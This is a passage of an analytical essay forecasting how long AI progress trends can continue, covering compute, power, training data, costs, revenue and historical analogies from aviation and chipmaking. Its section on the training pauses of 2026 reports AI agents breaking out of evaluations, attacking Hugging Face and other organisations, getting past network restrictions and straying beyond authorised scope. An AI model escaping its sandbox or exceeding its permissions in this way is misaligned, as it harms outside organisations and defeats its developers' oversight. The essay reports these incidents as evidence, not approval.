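The lower figure is close to an earlier projection in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to the paper as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York uses.

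More power stations would relieve a shortage of power, so a shortage is not a limit on how much electricity people can generate. But power stations take years to build, and AI companies have been tripling their demand annually. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Five more years of tripling would take it to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States today. Growth in power use will therefore almost certainly slow by 2030, even if no project fails for lack of electricity.

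Chip production has been growing more slowly than the leading labs. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips.

Labs can outgrow the chip industry only by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they began with 25%, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it after three years. If the world's stock instead kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, this would take nearly five years. Google, Meta and other buyers won't give up all their chips, so the labs' growth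 probably has to slow towards the industry's rate before then.

Labs could get more power for training by diverting it from their other work. Epoch AI has estimated that AI's power use splits about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Moving all of it to training would triple the power available for training, a one-time gain of 1.6 doublings. It would also leave no power for serving customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

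Memory may be the tightest part of the chip supply. By May 2026 it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory may therefore be a bottleneck of the kind that McNerney and colleagues modelled. But a temporary shortage would also raise memory's share of the cost, and supply can respond quickly. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled within one quarter of 2026, Epoch AI reports. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and newer models accounted for the rest of the increase.

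This makes a slowdown in compute growth more likely than an abrupt stop. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that existing trends in compute, data, hardware and energy could feasibly continue to 2030. It lists supply bottlenecks, changes in investor sentiment or regulation, and the automation of AI research as credible reasons for a deviation.

### Training data

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. If developers increase both at the same rate, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold each year, developers therefore need about 2.2 times as much text each year. If there were enough unused text to double the amount three more times, compute could double six times, which is about two and a half years of the trend.

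Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the analysis and expected models to use the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. OpenAI's agents were still improving quickly at research tasks in 2026, so if the first prediction was right, running out of high-quality text did not stop progress. The revised prediction is hard to check because leading companies rarely publish how much text they use. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* also predicts that natural text will run out in the late 2020s.

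These estimates have the same weakness as the 1977 estimate for lenses. The number of words people have published doesn't depend on training methods, but the usable stock depends on how strictly developers filter text, how many times a model can usefully train on the same page, and whether models can generate useful training text. The estimates of these factors reflect current practice, and new training methods may reduce the need for human text.

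*Slowdown After 2028* doubts that they have done so yet. It cites signs that the training behind reasoning models mostly brings out abilities a model already acquired from text. If that is right, a shortage of text would still hold back progress, but developers would notice it later.

### How long a training run can take

Longer training runs can add only a few doublings of compute. Extending a run from 100 days to 400 adds two, and another two would require a run of more than four years.

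A long run also becomes outdated before it finishes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms make each unit of training compute about 3.5 times as effective every year. Suppose a lab has to settle its algorithms when a run begins and wants to release the model on a fixed date. A run of L years uses algorithms that are L years old on that date, so the effective compute is proportional to

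L × 3.5^(−L)

This is largest when L is 1/ln(3.5), or 0.8 years. On these assumptions, a lab that trained for more than about ten months would do better to start later. A lab that can improve its algorithms during the run could benefit from training for longer, while one that has to wait for the next generation of chips should choose a shorter run.

Adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely. Each training step needs the results of the one before, and signals take time to travel between chips, so every step has a minimum duration. Epoch AI's 2024 study called the resulting speed limit the latency wall. The Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper puts this wall at around 2 × 10³¹ operations. It adds that runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations become inefficient on current hardware, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

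| Size of run | Operations | Doublings beyond Grok 4 | Date if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data movement starts to dominate | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5.3 | late 2027 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8.6 | spring 2029 |
| Latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ | 15.3 | early 2032 |

The speed of light is a fixed limit, but developers can train a model in fewer steps by processing more text in each one. Very large steps may make training less efficient, however. The date for the latency wall also depends on power and chips keeping pace until 2032, so the labs may well never reach the wall.

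### If compute grows more slowly

A shortage of chips or power matters for the performance trend only if slower growth in compute leads to slower progress. Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate how strong that link is. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms in turn come from experiments, which also use compute. If training and experiments keep a constant share of the total, this leads to

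growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

All growth here is on a logarithmic scale. The parameter γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and r measures how strongly algorithms respond to compute for experiments. The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%. For r they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. With those values, the horizon gets nearly 0.9 doublings for every doubling of compute:

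| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months |
| 2.5 times | 10 months |
| 2 times | 14 months |
| 1.5 times | 23 months |

The first row is close to the long-run trend that METR measured. The second shows what would happen if the labs' compute grew only as fast as recent chip sales.

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in 2025. On these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

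*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029. If the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, its doubling time would rise from seven months to roughly two years.

The evidence for γ comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that vary in size but were trained with much the same algorithms within each family. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with similar slopes in both families. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR normally does. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

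The largest models improved a little less than the straight line predicts. Part of this shortfall disappeared when Whitfill and colleagues corrected for how developers had divided compute between model size and data. When they allowed γ to keep falling as models grow, the delays became much longer, increasing from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

The opposite error is also possible. In the model, compute limits research on algorithms and the number of researchers does not. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But the model excludes by assumption the possibility that AI systems could do the research themselves and make much better use of the same computers, in which case progress could speed up even as the growth of compute slowed.

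Recent data also don't fully fit the model. It assumes that compute and the horizon both grow at constant rates, but METR's horizon has grown faster since 2024, while OpenAI's computing power kept growing about fourfold a year. This could mean that other sources of progress, such as new training methods, have become more important, in which case a compute slowdown would slow progress less than the forecast suggests. The forecast remains untested because the slowdown it assumes would not begin until about 2028.

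### A limit on capability itself

Chips, power, data and time are inputs to a model, and limits on them are separate from any limit on how capable a model could become. There is no agreed estimate of that capability limit, so nobody can calculate how many doublings the time horizon has left. The ECI has no natural maximum either, and the 100% ceiling on individual benchmarks is a limit of the tests.

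Human performance at least provides a lower bound on what is physically possible. Skilled people have completed most of METR's tasks with brains that run on about 20 watts. A horizon of 16 hours would have to double about seven times to reach a working year, or 2,000 hours. People complete projects of that length, so no law of physics rules out a machine that does the same.

Human abilities are not evidence about the limits of language models, because the brain has a different design, just as a jet's speed is not evidence about the limits of propellers. Human performance is not an upper bound either, since computers already exceed it at arithmetic and chess.

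If the present method has a limit, it might first look like a shortage of compute. Suppose γ fell from 0.45 to 0.3 as models grew. To keep the horizon doubling every seven months, labs would have to increase compute about eightfold a year instead of fourfold. They would probably fail, and observers would blame the supply of chips or electricity, although that supply might be growing as fast as ever. Researchers could tell the difference by repeating Whitfill and colleagues' comparison, training models of several sizes with the same algorithms and checking whether the largest still gain as much from each doubling of compute as smaller ones do.

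## Economic value and the willingness to keep paying

Aircraft speed stopped rising while further progress was still possible, because the next step cost more than buyers or governments would pay.

### Why airliners cruise at 500 knots

The cruising speed of propeller airliners rose from about 100 to 300 knots in 20 years, according to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, so airliners needed jet engines to go much faster. Jets reached about 450 knots by the end of the 1950s. Airliners cruised at about 500 knots in 1999, compared with the roughly 4,000 they would have reached if speeds had kept tripling every 20 years. The report predicted no significant increase over the next 50 years because of physical limits and costs.

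Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, about 570 knots at cruising altitude, which makes faster flight expensive but not impossible. Concorde, which Britain and France developed with public money, carried passengers at about 1,170 knots from 1976 to 2003. On an Atlantic crossing it burned roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747, which had about four times as many seats. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered service. British Airways eventually made an operating profit from its Concordes, largely because the two governments had written off the development costs. Revenue from the flights could cover the cost of running them but not the cost of designing the aircraft, so no company had a good reason to pay for a faster successor.

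The benefit of extra speed also shrinks as aircraft get faster. The last column of this table shows what each doubling is worth on a flight of 3,000 nautical miles, about the distance from London to New York, to a passenger who values an hour at $100:

| Cruising speed | Flight time | Time saved by the doubling | Value to the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 knots | 24 hours | | |
| 250 knots | 12 hours | 12 hours | $1,200 |
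| 500 knots | 6 hours | 6 hours | $600 |
| 1,000 knots | 3 hours | 3 hours | $300 |
| 2,000 knots | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | $150 |

A passenger who valued an hour at $1,000 would have paid $3,000 for Concorde's roughly doubled speed, but there were too few such passengers to fill a large fleet. Manufacturers instead made improvements that tracking speed alone would miss. New aircraft became 1% to 2% more fuel-efficient each year, and the range of long-distance airliners grew from about 5,000 to more than 8,000 nautical miles.

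Governments kept paying for faster military aircraft for longer. A German propeller plane set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, and the SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, so the record doubled about every 17 years. The SR-71's record still stands. If the trend had continued, the record would now be about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a spacecraft in low orbit. Pilots had already flown faster than the SR-71 in the X-15, a rocket plane that reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it didn't qualify for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. Meanwhile, reconnaissance satellites had reduced the military value of very fast aircraft.

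The history of Concorde casts doubt on Scott Alexander's suggestion, on Astral Codex Ten, that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next kind of engine. Two governments and more than a dozen airlines misjudged what speed was worth, just as lithography experts misjudged what lenses could do.

### When a doubling is worth paying for

For a doubling to go ahead, its value has to exceed its cost, and someone has to be able to collect enough of that value to pay for it:

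s × V > C

V is what the doubling is worth to everyone who benefits from it, and s is the share of V that whoever pays for the doubling can expect to collect. C is the full cost of the doubling, including research, equipment and any extra running costs.

In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC planned to move from silicon wafers 300 millimetres across to 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area and would have made each chip cheaper. But equipment makers would have had to redesign almost all of their machines, while most of the savings would have gone to the chipmakers. Because the equipment makers were reluctant to invest, the industry dropped the plan within a decade.

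The condition also gives a rough way to count how many doublings are left. Suppose the cost of a doubling grows by a factor c each time and its value by a factor v. If R is the current ratio of collectable value to cost, sV/C, the ratio falls to 1 after

ln(R) / ln(c/v)

further doublings. If the next doubling is worth eight times its cost, and each one costs twice as much as the last but is worth the same, R reaches 1 after three doublings. For aircraft, the value in hours also halved each time, so on the same assumption about cost c/v would be 4, and there would be only 1.5 doublings left. If value grows as fast as cost, the condition never fails.

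As with physical limits, a rough estimate of the technology's value is still useful. With c/v equal to 2, overestimating that value tenfold puts the predicted end of the trend only 3.3 doublings too late. Knowing whether value is keeping up with cost is more important.

Even when a doubling is worth its cost, it may be better to wait. If it costs $10 billion this year and would cost $7 billion next year, going ahead now makes sense only if an extra year of use is worth more than $3 billion. If companies wait, progress continues, but more slowly than the trend. Competition usually pushes them to go ahead early, since the first to offer a better product can take customers from the others.

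### Who can afford a chip factory

Moore's law has required ever more expensive factories as well as ever more researchers. Rock's law, an industry rule named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Actual costs have risen somewhat more slowly, from over $1 billion for an advanced factory in the mid-1990s to around $20 billion by the early 2020s.

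The trend in chips continued even though many chipmakers stopped paying to keep up with it. More than 20 manufacturers made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained after GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018. GlobalFoundries described this as a business decision, not a technical one. With sales of about $6 billion a year, it could not afford to keep paying for leading-edge factories, whereas TSMC had enough customers to go ahead with the same generation.

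This kind of concentration can support a trend for only a limited time. Suppose the number of equal-sized companies falls from 24 to three while total sales stay the same. Each survivor then sells eight times as much and can afford factories eight times as expensive, which is three doublings of factory cost. Going from three companies to one adds only 1.6 more doublings. Epoch AI counts five leading AI labs. If they were equal in size and pooled their compute, the combined lab would have five times as much as each had alone. That is 2.3 doublings, or one year of growth at the recent pace.

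### What AI costs and what it earns

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware in 2026. That would be an increase of 77%. Total spending has climbed because usage is growing faster than unit costs are falling, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Not all of the four companies' spending is for AI, but other companies also invest in AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

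The revenue figures are harder to compare because labs often publicise a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this can be far more than it earned in the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
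|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four firms, 2025 | $410 billion | Press count from company results |
| Capital spending by four firms, 2026 | $725 billion | Company plans |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Prospectus; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of July 2026 | $65 billion | Press report citing an unnamed source |
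| OpenAI's run rate, August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press reports, unaudited |
| Run rate of all generative AI, June 2026 | $175 billion | Estimate by the newsletter Exponential View |

The unnamed source appears to have been right, since Anthropic's revenue for July to September works out to $68 billion a year, slightly above the figure reported for the end of July. OpenAI's numbers can't be checked this way. The two companies also record revenue differently, as You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI’s most important number*. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share.

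You and Bye estimate that the two labs' combined run rate rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion during 2025 and reached $105 billion by August 2026. They know of almost no technology company that has grown so fast at this size. They suggest that coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of adoption that will soon fade, as growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT. Alternatively, each new level of capability may open a new market, in which case revenue will grow for as long as the models improve.

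Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third, though even the slower rate would multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but most of that reflects changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities, so it is weak evidence of whether customers pay enough for AI.

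Anthropic's computing cost is more informative. It rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, compared with the first nine months of 2025, implying a total of about $18.8 billion. Revenue grew about 13-fold over the same period, so the company spent about $1.70 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and 56 cents in 2026. At this company, at least, revenue has been growing faster than the largest cost.

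Much of that growth comes from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is good evidence that they found the product worth its price, but weaker evidence that they will pay for the next improvement, since some may only have been giving more of their staff access to current models.

### Bets on future revenue

Labs order computing capacity years before they know what it will earn. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and this spending has been growing fourfold a year. At the third-quarter rate, the commitments would cover 22 years of spending, but if spending kept quadrupling every year, they would cover only two and a half. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed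 to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 alone.

Someone has to finance the growth in AI compute until the revenue arrives. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four large firms and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Still, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute. But outside investors can change their minds quickly, and Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* lists disappointing revenue and technical setbacks among the things that could turn them against AI.

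If the equipment lasts five years, the four firms need roughly $227 billion a year in revenue to cover depreciation on the $1.1 trillion they spent or planned for 2025 and 2026. That is more than the entire generative AI industry's annualized revenue of $175 billion in June 2026, though some of the equipment is used for other purposes and the buildings last longer than five years. Another year of 77% growth in spending would raise annual depreciation to about $480 billion. To match that, industry revenue would have to grow 2.8-fold from its June level, which is slower than the two largest labs have been growing.

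If revenue falls short, companies will probably cut new construction and keep their existing data centres open. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so owners have a strong reason to keep using the ones they have already built. Compute would then stop growing exponentially, but it would not shrink.

### How long spending can grow by 77% a year

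World output is about $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates. If it grows by 5% a year, including inflation, and the four firms' spending keeps growing by 77%, the shares are:

| Year | Spending by the four firms | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 23% |

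Investment of all kinds, from housing to railways, makes up about a quarter of world output. Four companies can't take nearly all of it, so their spending growth has to slow by the early 2030s, and probably well before then. An error in the starting figures would hardly change this, since even if only half of the spending were for AI, AI spending would reach any given share of world output only about 16 months later.

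In a similar calculation, You and Bye find that revenue would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means that either the growth will slow within six years or AI will have transformed the economy.

AI could raise world output enough to support more spending, but a forecast for the 2030s that relies on this does more than extend a trend. It also assumes that AI will already have produced faster economic growth than the world has ever seen.

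If spending instead levelled off as a share of output and grew by 5% a year, while chips' computing power per dollar kept rising by about 30% a year, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold annually. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, METR's time horizon would double roughly every two and a half years rather than every seven months.

### The dispute over running costs

A lab pays once to train a model, but someone pays for computing every time the model does a task. If each improvement in capability makes the model much more expensive to run, the measured trend may continue while the newest capabilities become too expensive to use.

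Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examined this possibility using a METR chart of performance against cost. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of completing a task divided by the time the task takes a person. On METR's chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. At their most economical task length, the agents' hourly costs range from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

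Costs rose steeply as the agents approached the longest tasks they could do. Near that limit, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, or $240 instead of $10. GPT-5 fails about half of the two-hour tasks, so each success costs about twice that, before counting the time someone spends finding the failures.

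Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He calls this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from an unsustainable rise in spending per task. But he had only a few models to compare, did not plot their costs against release dates, and suspected that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that the cost per task can rise harmlessly because models now complete larger tasks. A person also charges eight times as much for eight hours of work as for one. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably does not come from an unsustainable increase in compute per task. Ord's hourly measure already accounts for task size, so the distinction does not refute his result.

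Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies mainly to another essay by Ord, on reinforcement learning. It accepts that new capabilities can be expensive at first but argues that their cost then falls. Ord had compared models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how cheap the same ability later becomes. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (units of text the model produces) in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because the newer model charged more per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. It warns that this may not last, because there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable agent.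 It also warns that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) contains evidence for both positions. It combines benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed. For the models that offered the best score for their price, that cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. The estimate for the programming test SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it was based on 13 data points, and its confidence interval included the possibility that the cost did not fall.

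The cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This supports Ord because the tests stayed the same, so longer tests can't explain the increase, though the best models also solved harder questions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond to higher spending. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from models chosen for good value, and adjusting for price left the rate of progress unchanged among the seven record-setting models.

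### How far affordable AI lags behind

Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing the same capability at different times. If an agent can first do a task at ten times the price of a human, and the price then falls fivefold a year, the agent matches the human's price after ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years. The delay is permanent for the trend as a whole, and it grows if each new capability starts out more expensive than the last.

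If the best model's hourly cost grows by a factor g each year, the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor f each year, and the time horizon doubles every T months, then the horizon that is affordable at human wages doubles every

T × (1 + ln g / ln f)

months. With g equal to 3, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, and T equal to seven months, the results are:

| Yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability | Doubling time of the affordable horizon |
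|---|---|
| 13-fold | 10 months |
| 5-fold | 12 months |
| 1.7-fold (40%) | 22 months |

The formula applies only once new capabilities start out more expensive than people. An agent that costs 40 cents an hour is affordable immediately.

The rows of the table use quite different measures of price. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a 13-fold annual fall in the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance. The 40% figure comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimated how the list price per token changed between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of equal capability. The 95% interval for Zhu's main estimate is wide, ranging from a fall of 10% a year to 59% a year, and Zhu's price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

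Zhu's index covers the whole market, not only the cheapest models, and it doesn't count how many tokens a task takes. A model that needs fewer tokens can make work cheaper even if the price per token stays the same. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, included a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu's figure therefore doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

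Some of the savings in running costs come from spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the computing power a model needs per use tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training it. If training budgets stopped growing, prices might fall more slowly too.

Falling AI prices help users but make it harder for a lab to recover its investment. If the price of a given capability falls sevenfold a year and sales volumes don't change, a model earns only about six months' revenue at the starting rate over its lifetime. Labs have earned much more than that because usage has grown enormously. One participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* interprets OpenAI as arguing more generally that costs rise exponentially but so does the value of what the models do. Anthropic's falling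 compute cost per dollar of revenue supports this so far, but the data cover only one company and less than two years.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed work that was feasible and in demand. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

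OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past network restrictions, and that OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. According to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

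Neither technical obstacles nor weak demand explains these decisions. OpenAI had a finished model to release, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter when it suspended part of its training. Both labs also kept their basic approach unchanged.

The pauses are still weak evidence against the claim that the three conditions guarantee a trend. At one doubling every seven months, a two-week delay leaves the time horizon less than 5% below trend, far too small a gap for METR to detect. A year's pause would leave it at less than a third of the trend level. METR and Epoch AI also track the best model from any company, so a pause at one lab flattens their graphs only if its rivals don't overtake it.

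Economic value can reasonably explain why a company pauses its own training. An agent that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, and these belong in C along with chips and salaries. Value explains a pause less well when a government forbids something that buyers and sellers both want. The US banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. The ban closed most American routes to Concorde, regardless of how much passengers would have paid.

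Permission therefore makes sense as a fourth condition, which holds as long as nobody with the power to stop the leading developers chooses to do so. A forecaster would judge it by evidence such as accidents, new laws and the attitudes of company boards, which differs from the evidence for the other three. Permission can also fail much faster. Problems with costs and revenues usually become visible over several quarters, while OpenAI began a broad pause within five days of an incident on 20 September.

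## What counts as the same basic approach

A forecaster can look up a company's revenue or a transistor's leakage, but not the date when engineers changed their basic approach. Whether they changed it at all depends on how "basic approach" is defined, and researchers who study technology have proposed several definitions.

### Paradigms, guideposts and domains

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi introduced the idea of a technological paradigm, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigms. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes a paradigm as what the engineers in a field share: the problems they think worth solving, the scientific principles they rely on, the ways they search for solutions and the standards by which they judge a product. A trajectory is the direction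 in which they improve the technology while the paradigm lasts.

Vacuum tubes and transistors belong to different paradigms. Engineers who worked on tubes tried to reduce heat loss, maintain a good vacuum, and make the tubes smaller and more reliable. With transistors, heat loss mattered less at first and miniaturisation mattered far more. Even without measuring performance, an observer at the time could have noticed that the problems had changed.

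Devendra Sahal's guidepost is a design rather than a body of shared knowledge, so the approach stays the same as long as engineers keep the design's essential features. A field can have a paradigm without a guidepost. Drug researchers share a paradigm, according to Dosi and Nelson, but two drugs for the same disease may be completely different molecules, so the field has no common design to keep or change.

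Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, defines a technological domain as a set of products that perform the same general function using the same recognisable body of knowledge. Batteries and flywheels both store energy, but they belong to different domains because batteries depend on electrochemistry and flywheels on mechanics.

Magee's group has turned this definition into a procedure. Until 2015, the US patent office classified patents under two systems, and patents that share a class in both tend to share a function and a body of knowledge. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) searched for every such overlap that contained enough patents. They found 1,757 domains, which together contain 97% of US patents.

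### One technology or several

Even a precise definition leaves open how finely to divide a technology. Guo, Park and Magee (2016), in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure*, give batteries as an example of a domain and each type of battery as a sub-domain. They estimate the yearly rate of improvement, k, from patents with a formula that Magee had developed with Christopher Benson:

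k = −31.1285 + 0.0155 × (average year of publication) + 0.1406 × (average citations within three years)

Suppose that patents on an older type of battery date from 1995 on average and receive two citations each, while patents on a newer type date from 2005 and receive three. The formula gives improvement of about 8% a year for the older type, 45% for the newer one and, if each type has the same number of patents, 25% for batteries as a whole. A switch from the older type to the newer one is a change of approach for someone forecasting either type, but ordinary progress for someone forecasting batteries as a whole.

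Experts differ on what counts as the same approach, even for the same machines. Dosi and Nelson cite aircraft from the DC-3 to the Airbus A380 as an example of a single trajectory, although the DC-3 had propellers and the A380 has jets. Magee's (2008) slides, *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, plot aircraft piston engines and gas turbines as separate series. Both choices are reasonable, since an aircraft manufacturer can replace the engines and still make aircraft.

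Computing has had anything from one approach to dozens, depending on the level of description:

| Level | What engineers used | Changes of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Machines that calculate | None |
| Kind of machine | Mechanical calculators, then electronic computers | One |
| Switching device | Gears, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits | Four |
| Manufacturing process | Each new generation of chips | Dozens |

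A forecaster can claim that the basic approach behind any trend is unchanged by describing it generally enough, but then the condition holds for nearly every technology and can't be used to distinguish trends that will last from those that won't. Under the most specific description, the approach changes every few years, usually with no effect on the trend.

The most sensible rule is to describe the approach at the same level of generality as the measurement. The number of transistors on a chip applies only to one kind of technology, while calculations per dollar can be measured for any kind of computer. METR's time horizon also measures what a system can do rather than how it works, so its trend could continue through a change of method, whether or not reasoning models count as one.

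### Computing since the nineteenth century

The longest records of computing measure functions that successive devices have performed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalysed six series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The series cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured both with and without accounting for cost, and five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the processing series run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

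All six trends continued through several changes of approach, but none kept a constant doubling time. In every series, Nagy and colleagues could reject a single exponential in favour of a curve whose doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. Such a curve can't continue indefinitely. If a doubling time of two years shrank by 25 days every year, it would reach zero after 29 years, when performance would have to be infinite.

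Two exponentials joined at a break also fitted every series significantly better than a single exponential. The data weren't enough to tell whether progress had sped up gradually or all at once. William Nordhaus, using his own measurements of computing speed, had found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. A forecaster who extended the pre-war trend would have correctly predicted that progress would continue after mechanical calculators were replaced, but would have badly underestimated how fast.

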